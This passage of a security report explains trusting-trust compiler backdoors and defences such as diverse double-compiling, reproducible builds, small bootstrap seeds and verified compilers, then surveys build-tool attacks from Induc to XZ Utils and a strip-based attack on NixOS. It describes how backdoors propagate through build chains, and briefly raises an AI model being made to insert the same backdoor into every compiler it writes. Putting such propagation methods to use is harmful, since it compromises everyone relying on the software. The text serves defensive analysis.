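In DDC, errors of this kind tend to cause false alarms. To cause a false match, an error would have to reproduce the attacker's backdoor exactly, which is extremely unlikely. A tester can therefore start with an imperfect compiler and treat each mismatch as a bug to trace. But an innocent bug that both compilers share could survive in both chains and go unnoticed.

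Independence is a harder problem, because a model may repeat the design and mistakes of existing compilers even when it writes in a different language. Regehr notes that Codex's training data contains many C compilers, and that current models are good at carrying ideas from one programming language to another. This resemblance doesn't by itself spread a backdoor that exists only in GCC's binary, because the model would learn from source code that doesn't contain it.

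Carlini's compiler has more direct links to GCC. It had no reliable assembler or linker, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration, and it called GCC for one part of starting Linux on PCs. His tests also used GCC as a reference. They compiled most of Linux with GCC and the rest with the new compiler to find the files the new one mistranslated. Anyone using the new compiler to check GCC would have to replace the borrowed tools. The new compiler is also written in Rust, so its binary depends on rustc and everything in rustc's ancestry.

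Repeating DDC with ten compilers written by one model would add much less assurance than repeating it with ten from separate organisations, because anyone who could make the model insert a particular backdoor might be able to compromise all ten. The attacker would still need every backdoor to match the one in cA. The backdoors would also have to appear in the source that the model wrote, where a reviewer could find them. But somebody has to read that source, and Regehr says of this compiler that he doesn't care to try to understand it.

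Testers could reduce this risk by using models from different companies and asking them for much smaller compilers. Camlboot's 3,000-line interpreter, for example, is short enough for a person to read in full.

Neither Carlini nor Regehr reports using the compiler for DDC. Using it to test a current version of GCC would take an extra step, because GCC's source now includes C++, which a C compiler can't compile. Courant and colleagues identify version 4.7 as the last GCC written in C, and it can build later ones. A tester could therefore build GCC 4.7 with the AI-written compiler, then build newer versions in turn, and treat the whole chain of compilers as cT.

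## Reproducible builds, small bootstrap seeds and verified compilers

To trust that a downloaded binary e corresponds to its source s, a user needs to know that somebody really produced e by running a particular compiler c on s, and that c translated s faithfully. Reproducible builds let outsiders check the first condition. The second depends on c, which DDC can test if a suitable second compiler exists. Developers have also tried to justify confidence in c either by building it up from a program so small that a person can read every byte, or by proving mathematically that it translates correctly.

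### Where differences between builds come from

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce bit-for-bit identical output. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare the result with the published file. If an attacker breaks into one build machine, or swaps a file on a download server, honest rebuilders elsewhere will get different bytes.

Many builds fail this test for innocent reasons:

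- **Timestamps.** A build tool writes the current date and time into its output, so two builds five minutes apart differ.
- **Build paths.** Compilers often record the directory that held the source, to help with debugging. One person's binary then contains `/home/anna/project` and another's contains `/build/project`.
- **Ordering.** A tool that packs files into an archive may take them in whatever order the disk lists them, and two disks can list the same files differently.

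Developers usually remove the causes of differences between builds. They take the date from the last source change instead of from the clock, replace the real path with a fixed one, and sort the files before packing them.

In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) lists "timestamps" six times among the common causes of unreproducible builds before he mentions build paths. Dates mattered less in another distribution, NixOS. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) traced about 15% of its reproducibility failures to them.

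### How rebuilders check Debian

When one of Debian's machines builds a package, it also writes a file that records the build environment, including the versions of the tools. A rebuilder runs a program called rebuilderd, which works through these steps:

1. It reads the recorded list and installs the same versions of the tools in an isolated environment.
2. It builds the package from source there.
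3. It compares the result, bit for bit, with the package that Debian distributes.

Levsen gave these results in May 2026. Trixie is Debian's current stable release and forky is the next one.

| Packages | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forky, for ordinary PCs | 97.2% | 512 |
| Forky, for any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Trixie, for ordinary PCs | 95.6% | 803 |
| Trixie, for any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
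| Trixie security updates, for ordinary PCs | 82.7% | 15 |

The low rate for security updates is concerning because users install them quickly and have good reason to want them checked, but it is based on only 15 source packages.

The day after the talk, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce it, and does the same to an existing package that stops being reproducible. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

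Debian also has an older test that deliberately varies the conditions between two builds to find hidden causes of difference. Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of packages in forky for ordinary PCs as passing it. Some people call the newer test the easy one. Gevers replied in a follow-up message that it checks whether somebody can reproduce the binaries users actually run, which is what users care about.

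Users can now act on the results. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer asks two independent rebuilders for a signed statement that they have reproduced a package before it installs that package. The installation fails unless the rebuilders have also reproduced every package it depends on. In Levsen's example of a real system, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible, so a strict user would have to replace them or make exceptions.

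The value of such statements depends on how many independent people make them. Levsen counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian and asked his audience to set up more: "do you really want to put all your trust in me???"

### Nix and Go

Nix is a program for building and installing software, and NixOS is the Linux system based on it. Each Nix package has a recipe that fixes all its inputs, and Nix builds it in a closed environment where it cannot pick up anything else from the machine. This alone does not make every build reproducible. For *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) rebuilt packages from 29 points between 2015 and 2024. Nearly all still built, but only 35% of those from 2015 came out identical to the original. The rate reached 93% in 2024, even though the collection had grown throughout. Fixed inputs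 help, but developers also had to remove dates and other sources of variation from the builds one at a time.

Nix does not show these differences by itself, because it names each output after its recipe, so two different binaries from the same recipe get the same name. In *Lila*, Malka and Engelen (2026) describe a system in which a participant's computer, after a build, calculates one cryptographic hash of the recipe and another of the output's contents, signs them, and sends them to a server. If two participants report the same recipe hash but different content hashes, the build is not reproducible or somebody has tampered with it. A trial has collected more than 150,000 reports. All reports go to one central server, which Malka and Engelen count as a limitation.

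The Go toolchain's official binaries have been reproducible since version 1.21, released in 2023, and Go's developers rebuild them every night and publish the results. The build compiles the compiler with itself until the starting compiler no longer affects the output, much as GCC's three stages do. A rebuilder can therefore start from a different Go compiler, on a different operating system, and should still get the official file as long as that compiler has no trap door. Most Debian packages, by contrast, would differ if built with a different compiler.

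### Ten rebuilders with the same infected compiler

Let X be the infected compiler from the first section and l the clean source of the login program. X(l) is then a login binary with a trap door. Suppose ten honest people each check the published login binary on their own computer. The build record lists X as the compiler, so all ten install X and run it on l. Each gets X(l), which matches the published file, but the binary still accepts the attacker's password.

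More rebuilders would not help, because the comparison can detect only changes that affect some builds and not others, and X makes the same change every time. Removing timestamps and other variations even suits this attacker, since X's additions are as repeatable as the rest of its output.

Reproducible builds have this weakness because their definition requires "the same tools", which includes the same compiler binary. Debian's rebuilders copy the recorded tools because a different compiler would cause mismatches even without tampering. The people and machines vary, but the compiler stays the same, whereas DDC varies the compiler. The infected NixOS seed in the next section is an example of this weakness.

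In an abstract reprinted by Reproducible Builds, Muto and Suzaki warn that rebuilding "may reproduce unintended or compromised builds without detection". They propose recording which files a build reads so that outsiders can confirm it used the intended tools. This would expose a secretly substituted compiler, but not a trap door in the compiler everyone intended to use.

### A compiler that fits in 357 bytes

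The ten rebuilders need a compiler whose ancestry they can check. Every compiler's ancestry goes back to some ready-made binary, called the bootstrap seed, and for a long time these seeds were far too large to read. GNU Guix, a software distribution that builds its packages from source, once started from about 250 megabytes of binaries, which its developers called "practically non-auditable". By 2020, they had cut this to about 60 megabytes.

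In April 2023, the Guix developer Nieuwenhuizen (2023), in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, announced that the compilers at the bottom of the chain now came from a program of 357 bytes called hex0. It does one thing. It reads a text file containing pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the bytes that those digits stand for. One line of its own source is:

```
58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments
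```

The program reads `5` and `8`, writes a single byte with the value 5 × 16 + 8 = 88, and ignores the comment. The processor treats that byte as an instruction to take a value off the stack.

Hex0's source uses the same notation, so hex0 can build itself, and the result is identical to the seed. An infected compiler could pass the same test, but anyone can also check hex0's translation by eye, because each pair of digits in the source gives exactly one byte and any byte in the seed without a matching pair would stand out. For this reason, Guix's manual treats the seed as source code.

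The developers then climb from hex0 in small steps:

| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Labels, so that programmers no longer have to work out the distance of each jump by hand |
| M0 | Names for instructions, which makes it a simple assembler |
| cc_x86 | A very small C compiler |
| M2-Planet | A compiler for a larger part of C |
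| GNU Mes | A Scheme interpreter in about 5,000 lines of simple C, with a C compiler written in Scheme |
| tcc | The Tiny C Compiler, in a version with 31 patches |
| GCC 2.95.3, then GCC 4.9.4 | A production compiler |

At each step, the tools already built compile the source of the next one. If those tools translate faithfully and the source describes a faithful compiler, the resulting binary is also a faithful compiler. The same argument applies at every step from hex0 to GCC. A trap door that exists only in old GCC binaries cannot get into the new one, because the build uses none of those binaries.

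The argument holds only if the sources of every stage are clean, including old versions of GCC and the 31 patches to tcc. A backdoor written openly in any of them would pass to the later stages. People can read these sources, but GCC would take far longer than the 357-byte seed, which can be read in an afternoon.

### Auditing a seed for Nix

Helsing, a European defence technology company, applied the same approach to Nix. Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes a 256-byte version of hex0, consisting of 84 bytes of headers that Linux uses to load the program and 172 bytes of code. Reviewers made 121 checks on it and found no failures. They also compared the early tools with versions of the same programs in other notations, where a discrepancy would have been easy to notice.

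They listed every request that the next few tools, up to the small C compiler, make to the operating system. A tool that only translates files has no reason to open a network connection or start another program, and none of them did. The review also found minor faults, such as some tools not noticing when an input file is missing and one instruction having a slightly wrong name in the source.

From this, Helsing concludes that a self-reproducing backdoor has "simply nowhere" to hide, but its own account contradicts this a few paragraphs later. Nix runs every step of the chain, and Helsing had compiled its copy of Nix with a compiler from an existing Linux distribution. If that compiler was infected, it could have produced a Nix that alters the results of later steps, and a clean seed would still lead to an infected GCC.

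Helsing proposes to close this loop by rebuilding Nix with the audited tools and comparing the result with the original copy. The two might well differ even if the original is clean, because different compilers translated the same source. A match would not prove the original clean either, because the suspect Nix would have controlled the build of the tools that rebuilt it and could have used that control to reproduce itself. The self-rebuild test has the same flaw. Helsing's other suggestion, to repeat the process on independent systems and compare the results, is better.

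### What lies underneath the seed

Guix uses a similar helper, a program called Guile, to run the first builds. Its ready-made binary takes up about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times as much as the seed. Nieuwenhuizen acknowledges this in the announcement and names removing the binary as the next task. More than 1,700 of Guix's roughly 23,000 packages also fell outside the chain because they depended on GHC, the Haskell compiler, which still needed an earlier GHC binary.

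The seed also has to run on a computer, where the kernel, the core of the operating system, reads the file from the disk and loads it into memory. As in a DDC test, an infected kernel could show an auditor the clean file and run something else. The kernel is a large binary that some earlier compiler produced, so the seed is less independent of old compilers than it appears. Below the kernel are the computer's start-up program, the disk's own software and the processor, and no one can check these by reading hex0.

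Nieuwenhuizen argues that Thompson's attack is possible only where people have not built everything from source. This is fair if "everything" includes the kernel and the hardware, but Guix's chain includes neither. Another project, live-bootstrap, starts from a tiny seed without an existing kernel and builds Linux from source, as the Linux news site LWN described in *Pulling Linux up by its bootstraps* (2024). It still doesn't cover the hardware. Guix has come close to building all its compilers from source. An attacker who can no longer hide in an old GCC has to corrupt a kernel or a build tool so that it recognises one of these small programs and interferes. The attack would also have to work in the same way on every machine where people repeat the bootstrap, or their results would differ.

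Maintaining the bootstrap chain takes effort because new versions of its programs can add dependencies. GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it since version 4.8, in 2013, and the GNU C library began to require Python in 2018. The people working on the bootstrap usually get around such changes by preserving an old version. This was harder for RISC-V, a newer family of processors, because GCC gained support for it only in a version that already required C++. Volunteers had to add RISC-V support to the much older GCC 4.6.5.

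### Proofs that stop at the source

A faithful chain of builds can still produce a compiler with ordinary bugs, because GCC's source has bugs. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source specifies. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy wrote and proved correct in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

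The proof covers the compiler as described in Coq. Coq translates that description into OCaml source code, which an ordinary OCaml compiler turns into a binary. The proof covers neither translation. Silva and Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that a compromised CompCert binary would invalidate every guarantee. Like the malicious binary in Goerigk's counterexample, the OCaml compiler could recognise CompCert's source and add a trap door to the binary it produces, even though the source has been proved correct. The independent rebuild of OCaml 4.07.1 described in the previous section is useful evidence against such a trap door, but only for that OCaml binary.

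### Proofs that include the binary

CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, avoids this gap by never handing the proved compiler to an unproved one. Its developers work in a proof assistant called HOL4. Let C be the compiler as a mathematical function inside HOL4, and let s be source code that HOL4 has shown to describe C. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For every program p, C(p) behaves as p specifies.
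2. C(s) = k, where k is a particular sequence of machine instructions.
3. Therefore k behaves as s specifies, which makes it a correct compiler.

CompCert's proof supplies the first premise. The second would normally come from running a compiler binary on s, but a binary like Goerigk's could return something other than C(s). CakeML's developers instead derive C(s) by logical steps in HOL4, so the equation is itself a theorem. This is slow, but s never passes through a compiler binary that could recognise it.

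In 2021, Magnus Myreen, one of CakeML's developers, published a much smaller compiler that uses the same method. It translates a simple Lisp-like language for 64-bit PC processors. It has little practical use as a compiler, but it is small enough for a reader to follow the whole argument, which is hard with CakeML.

Both proofs rest on things they do not cover. Users have to trust HOL4's small core, which checks each logical step, and the ML system that runs it. A backdoor in the ML system could make HOL4 accept a false equation, or alter the proved instructions on their way to the disk. Users also have to trust the ordinary tools that package those instructions as a file the operating system can load. The theorem describes a mathematical model of the processor, and the real chip may behave differently. The attacker's job is still harder than before. Infecting an ML system so that it subverts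 one HOL4 proof, without disturbing others or crashing, is much more delicate than adding a password check to a login program.

### Certificates from prime numbers

Silva and Pereira look for a check that does not depend on trusting any compiler or proof assistant. They borrow a device that Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to turn formulas into numbers. Give each symbol a number, give each position a prime (2, 3, 5 and so on), and raise each prime to the number of the symbol in that position. If a, + and b have the numbers 4, 3 and 7, then a + b becomes:

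2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000

Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the formula from the number.

Their compiler, Charon, applies this to programs. One procedure calculates a number, called a certificate, from the source. Another calculates one from the compiled instructions by looking for the pattern that each source construct should produce. In the statement `return 0;`, the constant 0 has the exponent 11 and `return` has 41, so the statement contributes 2¹¹ × 3⁴¹. The compiled version loads 0 into a register, copies it to the place for return values, and jumps back to the caller. The second procedure gives the first instruction the exponent 11 and the other two together 41, so the numbers agree. If the compiler had added a calculation, the second number would have extra factors.

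The meaning of a match follows from two of the paper's theorems. Here H(P) is the number of a source program P, L(B) is the number of a compiled program B, and Comp(P) is what Charon's translation rules produce from P.

- H(P) = L(Comp(P)) for every P, so faithful compilation preserves the number.
- If L(B₁) = L(B₂), then B₁ = B₂, so no two compiled programs share a number.

If a suspect binary B passes, then L(B) = H(P). By the first theorem, L(B) = L(Comp(P)), and by the second, B = Comp(P). The check therefore accepts exactly one compiled program for each source, the one that Charon's rules prescribe. A user could get the same assurance by applying those rules again independently and comparing the files. The certificate's advantage over this method depends on whether the two numbering procedures are easier to trust than a second copy of a very simple compiler.

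Unlike CompCert's proof, Silva and Pereira's theorems also do not show that the compiled patterns do what the source constructs mean. If Charon's rules translated addition wrongly, the certificates would still match. Their proofs are only sketches, and no proof assistant has checked them.

The largest difficulty is that Charon is far from a real compiler. It cannot optimise the compiled code, because reordering instructions or assigning them to actual registers would break the correspondence. The code it certifies needs an unlimited number of registers, which no processor has, so a later, uncertified step has to produce the program that runs. Its source language lacks recursive functions and arithmetic on memory addresses. As printed, the rule for negative constants gives a fractional exponent, so the certificate of a program containing −1 is not a whole number.

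Silva and Pereira tested 20 small programs. The length of a certificate, written as a list of factors, grew in proportion to program size, and calculating one from the source of the largest program took about 1.6 milliseconds. They measured only size and speed, and left testing the method against someone who forges a matching binary to future work.

They also say that their method needs no trusted verifier. A person can multiply out a certificate for `return 0;`, but anything larger requires Charon's two procedures, which are Python programs. The usual Python interpreter is compiled from C, and an infected one could report that two different numbers match. Charon is written in Python, not in the language it certifies, so it cannot certify the compiler, where Thompson's attack takes place. For now the proposal is a neat demonstration of checking by structure, but it offers GCC users no practical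 protection.

### Cost, coverage and what users still have to trust

| | Reproducible builds | Small bootstrap seed | Proof that includes the binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Fixing variations package by package, and rebuilding continually | Writing intermediate compilers and keeping old versions working | Expert proof work, with repairs whenever the compiler changes |
| Coverage | More than 90% of packages in Debian and Nix | The compilers in the chain and the packages built from them, on some processors | One compiler for one language |
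| Still trusted | The shared compiler and its ancestors | Every stage's source, the hardware and, in Guix, the build driver and the kernel | The proof assistant, the system that runs it, the processor model and the hardware |

Reproducible builds protect the most software for the least effort per package. Levsen reports 4,347 fixed reproducibility bugs in Debian, but many volunteers have shared that work over more than a decade. Reproducible builds are the natural defence against an attacker who controls one build server, but they do not protect against an infection that every builder shares.

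A full-source bootstrap removes much of that shared risk, and developers can build the chain once for everyone who uses the final compiler. It works best with reproducible builds. If people run the chain from the same seed on unrelated computers and get the same GCC binary, an attacker could have tampered with it only by corrupting the kernel or hardware of every computer in a matching way. Someone who runs the chain alone has evidence from only one computer.

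Proof gives the strongest assurance about the translation itself, and it is the only one of the three that also rules out accidental bugs in the compiler. It is also the hardest to extend, and nobody has a comparable proof for GCC, which builds most of Debian. CakeML can't replace GCC there because Debian's packages are largely C and C++ programs. CompCert compiles C, but its users would still have to trace the origin of their OCaml compiler.

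## Attacks on compilers and build tools since 2009

Since 2009, criminals and at least one government have used build tools to get malicious code into other people's software. Security researchers often compare these attacks with Thompson's, in which a build tool inserted a trap door that was absent from the source code, and the trap door reproduced itself when somebody rebuilt the tool from clean source. Several of the later attacks also hid from source review and relied on a build tool, at least in part. No known criminal or state attack has survived a rebuild of the tool from clean source, but in 2026 researchers built an attack that does.

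### Induc, a virus in Delphi's library

Delphi is a programming environment for Windows, based on the language Pascal. When it builds a program, it adds code from a standard library that comes already compiled. In August 2009 antivirus companies learned of a virus, Induc, that lived in this compiled library. Securelist's *A short history of Induc* describes how it spread:

1. Somebody runs an infected program on a computer that has Delphi, in any version from 4 to 7.
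2. The virus copies the source of one library file, adds itself to the copy, and compiles it.
3. It installs the result in place of the library's clean binary and deletes the altered source.
4. Every program that the developer then builds with that library contains the virus and can carry it to another developer's computer.

Developers who read their own source, or the library's, found nothing wrong. Induc did not change the compiler, which combined their clean source with an infected compiled copy of the library. Recompiling the library from its clean source would have removed the virus, at least until somebody ran an infected program again. EurekaLog's *Check your Delphi's installation* (2009) therefore told developers to delete the infected programs first, then reinstall Delphi and rebuild everything they had made with it.

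Cluley's *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses* reports that the security company Sophos received more than 3,000 different infected programs within about a day. Kaspersky (2009) counted 4,476 infected computers in August, and Securelist's *Monthly Malware Statistics* (2009) reported 5,947 in September. Both counts cover only Kaspersky's customers, and the September count leaves out its newest products. The infected programs included a popular media player, a messaging program, and Trojan horses for stealing bank details, whose writers had evidently compiled them with an infected copy of Delphi.

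Induc had spread for about a year before a mistake by its author led to its discovery. Infected programs crashed with "runtime error 3" on computers where an old Delphi installation had left damaged settings. Programmers on a Russian forum asked about the error, and on 12 August 2009 one of them, Aleksandr Alekseev, worked out the cause and alerted antivirus companies. The infection at PWB had also been discovered through its author's mistakes.

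The virus's code was easy to see in an infected file. *How clean is clean?* (Schouwenberg, 2009) suggests that automatic analysis missed the virus because it did nothing on a computer without Delphi. One antivirus company told EurekaLog that an infected sample "contains no malicious code".

The first version of Induc only copied itself, and Securelist doubted that criminals would adopt the method when simpler attacks were available. Two years later, a third version could download other malware, including a program that stole passwords. Lipovský (2011) explains in *Win32/Induc.C* that it also infected ordinary programs on USB sticks, so it no longer depended on Delphi to spread. But ESET's *The Induc virus is back* (2011) reported that this version made up under 1% of all Induc detections. Both accounts suggest that Thompson's lecture may have inspired the virus, but their only evidence is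 its resemblance to the attack he described.

### A doctored copy of Xcode

Xcode is Apple's official program for building iPhone apps. In 2015 its installer was almost 3 gigabytes, and downloads from Apple's servers could be very slow in China. Somebody posted links on Chinese developers' forums to copies on Baidu's file-sharing service. Unit 42's *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that all the copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 contained malicious code, which became known as XcodeGhost.

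The attacker had added a file of compiled code where Xcode looks for standard components. Xcode's linker then included that code in the apps developers built. The apps' own source stayed clean, and the apps passed Apple's review. On a user's phone, the attacker's code collected details such as the device's name, language and network type, and sent them to the attacker's servers.

Emails made public in a lawsuit against Apple show that 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps, according to Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*. Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the code to do harm.

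Chinese app developers reported the malware on the social network Weibo, and researchers at Alibaba analysed it. Anyone who had checked the installer's digital signature could have found it earlier, because the check listed the extra files.

Unit 42 calls XcodeGhost "compiler malware" and traces the idea to Thompson. As with Induc, though, the attacker supplied malicious code for the build tools to add to programs, without changing the compiler itself. XcodeGhost resembled Thompson's attack even less than Induc did, because an infected app did not infect other copies of Xcode. A developer could end the infection by installing Apple's own copy of Xcode and rebuilding the app.

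### SUNSPOT and the SolarWinds updates

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software that large organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders installed a program, which investigators named SUNSPOT, on the company's build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reports that the program checked once a second whether the server was building Orion. If it was, the program replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and restored the original.

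A failed build would have prompted an investigation, so SUNSPOT altered SolarWinds' source file only if it exactly matched the version the attackers expected. Thompson's trap door also depended on recognising particular text, and it too gave the compiler altered source while reviewers saw the clean version. But Thompson's code was inside the compiler, while SUNSPOT was a separate program that started with the server, and the compiler faithfully translated the source it received. Rebuilding the compiler would therefore neither have stopped SUNSPOT nor copied it, and a build on a clean machine would have had no backdoor.

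GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) says that the US government identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update in 2020, and that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims.

The security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and later informed SolarWinds, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. Neither SolarWinds nor its customers had found the backdoor by examining the build, although by then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for more than a year. SolarWinds first estimated that the break-in began in September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021), and its chief executive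 later put the date as early as January 2019.

An independent rebuild could have exposed SUNSPOT, but Orion's source was not public, so outsiders could not do one as they can for Debian.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project. Other accounts, probably false identities, pressed its maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 added a backdoor, which shipped in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

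The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. The malicious binary code was in the public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked it was only in the release archives that Jia Tan published, which distributions used to build their packages. On certain Linux systems, the script added the hidden code to the XZ library during the build. Anyone with a particular secret key could then run commands on an affected machine through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins.

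This backdoor was partly visible in the published source. A reviewer could have seen the script in the release archive but not in the repository, where most people would look. The package's own build instructions inserted the code, and the compiler and linker worked normally. Rebuilding from the same release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, so a reproducible-build check would not have detected it. Comparing a build from the repository with one from the release archive could have revealed it.

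Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processor time. The infected releases had reached the development versions of several major distributions, but few systems in everyday use.

Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu distribution, then discarded and rebuilt every binary package for its next release because the backdoor might have altered other packages while Canonical's machines were compiling them. A backdoor that altered other packages in this way could have come close to Thompson's, but this one did not copy itself into new builds. The project's original maintainer removed the malicious files and released a clean version.

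### The Shai-Hulud worm

JavaScript programmers share code through the public registry npm, and a typical program depends on many packages from it. In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through the registry. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, explains that the worm searched infected machines for passwords and access keys. If it found a developer's npm credentials, it logged in as that developer, added its code to the developer's other packages, and published the altered versions. The worm could then spread from anyone who installed one of them.

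CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the campaign to one package, @ctrl/tinycolor, and gives an early count of more than 180 compromised packages. CISA put the number at over 500. Security companies found the malicious code by examining the packages, and CISA cites their reports from 15 and 16 September.

Shai-Hulud copied itself without further help from its author, but it spread through stolen accounts rather than a compiler. Its code was in the published packages, where a reader could find it. Rebuilding a package from the project's clean source removed the worm.

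Similar worms have followed. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes several from this year. One of them, ChainDrop, infected more than 400 packages with over two billion installations a month, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count.

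Cleaning up after an attack can run into a problem like Thompson's. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that companies using their own published packages internally risked reinstalling the Shai-Hulud worm from those packages when they restored a cleaned system. The security company Sygnia advises such victims to rebuild their whole build process from trusted sources. Unlike a trap door in an infected compiler, however, the worm is visible to anyone who reads an infected package.

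### How close these attacks came to Thompson's

| Attack | Was the malicious code absent from the source? | Did a build tool insert it? | Did it survive a rebuild of that tool from clean source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induc | Yes | Yes, from an infected library | No |
| XcodeGhost | Yes | Yes, from an added file | No |
| SUNSPOT | Yes, except during the build | No, a separate program changed the compiler's input | No, it was never part of the compiler |
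| XZ Utils | Partly | Yes, on instructions hidden in the release | No |
| Shai-Hulud | No | No | No |

Induc came closest to Thompson's attack, because it spread from a programming tool to the programs built with it, and from those programs to other copies of the tool. But a developer could have removed Induc by deleting every infected program and recompiling the library from clean source. With Thompson's attack, recompiling the compiler from clean source would have produced another infected compiler.

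The SolarWinds intruders had the skill and access for something closer to Thompson's attack, but they didn't need it because SUNSPOT stayed on the build server for as long as they wanted to use it. Stealing a developer's password is easier than either. A self-reproducing backdoor is most useful to an attacker who expects to lose access and wants the infection to continue for years.

The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because Induc and the XZ backdoor were both discovered through flaws in their own code. An attack without such flaws might not appear in this table.

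### A trusting-trust attack without a compiler

In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) carried out Thompson's attack on a copy of NixOS that they built for the purpose. They used strip, a small program that never reads source code. Many build systems run strip after compiling and linking to make the binary smaller by removing names and other information that the program does not need to run.

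The NixOS seed contains about twenty ready-made programs, including a compiler and strip. The build uses them to produce a standard set of tools in several stages, and then uses those tools to build other packages. The researchers assumed an attacker who can replace one program in the seed but cannot change any source code or build instructions. They replaced strip. If strip₀ is the altered copy in the seed, the infection spreads as follows:

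1. The compiler builds a new copy, strip₁, from clean source. At this point strip₁ is clean.
2. The build runs strip₀ on strip₁, as it does on other new binaries. strip₀ tidies the file and also adds the attacker's code.
3. A later stage builds strip₂ from clean source and runs strip₁ on it, with the same result.

The finished set of tools no longer refers to anything in the seed, but its copy of strip is infected and adds the attacker's code to the programs it processes.

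According to Malka and colleagues, a tool can carry an attack of this kind if it meets three conditions:

- The build relies on a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
- An earlier copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
- The modified copy later does the same job for other builds.

Of nearly forty programs examined that NixOS uses in its builds, only strip and patchelf, which adjusts where a finished program looks for its libraries, clearly met all three conditions. The tools that copy new programs into place might also meet them, depending on how each package installs itself. Tools that edit source text or unpack archives do not normally rewrite finished binaries, so they cannot pass on an infection this way.

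To measure the attack's reach, the researchers built NixOS's graphical installer with the infected tools. The added code only printed a message when a program started. Of the 3,791 programs in the installer that a user can run from the command line, all printed the message except Firefox, whose build instructions turn strip off. The attack infected programs written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go, because strip works on finished binaries.

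Every package built successfully, and NixOS's functional tests passed. These tests simulate a person using programs or installing the system in a complete virtual machine. They check that programs do what they should, and are poor at detecting anything extra that a program does.

The altered strip spreads through the build process and, unlike Thompson's compiler, does not have to recognise any source text, so programmers can rewrite strip's source without removing the infection. It would fail to spread if a distribution stopped running strip on new copies of strip.

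### Why standard checks miss it

Reproducible builds do not help if all the rebuilders start from the same seed, because they then share an infected strip, just as the ten rebuilders shared an infected compiler.

DDC also fails if the tester applies it to the compiler alone. Suppose a distribution publishes its compiler as S(x), where x is the unstripped binary and S is the distribution's strip program. If the tester rebuilds the compiler from an independent one, gets the same x, and then runs the distribution's strip, the result is S(x) again. The two files match even if S added malicious code to both.

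This does not contradict Wheeler's theorem. He defines "compiler" broadly enough that the altered `strip` is part of the trusted compiler, so the trusted compiler is not accurate. If a tester also replaced `strip` with an independent copy, the resulting file would not contain the added code, and the comparison would fail.

Signed records of each build step would not reveal the attack either, because every step runs exactly as the instructions say. Several other defences could work:

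- **A full-source bootstrap.** The build would never use the altered strip if it started from a seed small enough to read and built strip from source before using it.
- **Seeds of different origin.** If two groups built the same tools from unrelated seeds, an infection in one seed would make their binaries differ, provided the builds were otherwise reproducible.
- **A separate check of strip.** A tester could build strip from its source on an unrelated system and run it on the same file as the suspect copy. Two honest copies should give identical output.
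- **Inspection of the binaries.** The added code is in the files, and a tool that the attacker has not altered can display it.

For the attack to work, someone must also get an altered program into the seed. Malka and colleagues suggest that an attacker might break into the system that produces the seed or persuade maintainers to accept a new one. In the XZ case, the attacker spent years winning that kind of trust.

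### Limits of the strip study

Malka and colleagues made their prototype easy to detect. It signalled its presence whenever an infected program ran and labelled its code inside each file, so the study doesn't measure how well a hidden version would escape notice. Malka and colleagues argue that an attacker could keep the code inactive in everything except new copies of strip until it reached its target, perhaps years later, but they did not test this.

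The prototype works only on programs for one processor family and excludes shared libraries and some less common kinds of program. The researchers don't consider these restrictions fundamental. Other distributions bootstrap differently and may not run strip by default, so the attack might need changes to work there.

The experiment also covered only one bootstrap of one version of NixOS. It shows that an infection can pass through every stage of that bootstrap, but not that the infection would survive years of changes to the build process or pass into the next seed that NixOS's maintainers produce.

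## Hidden backdoors in trained models

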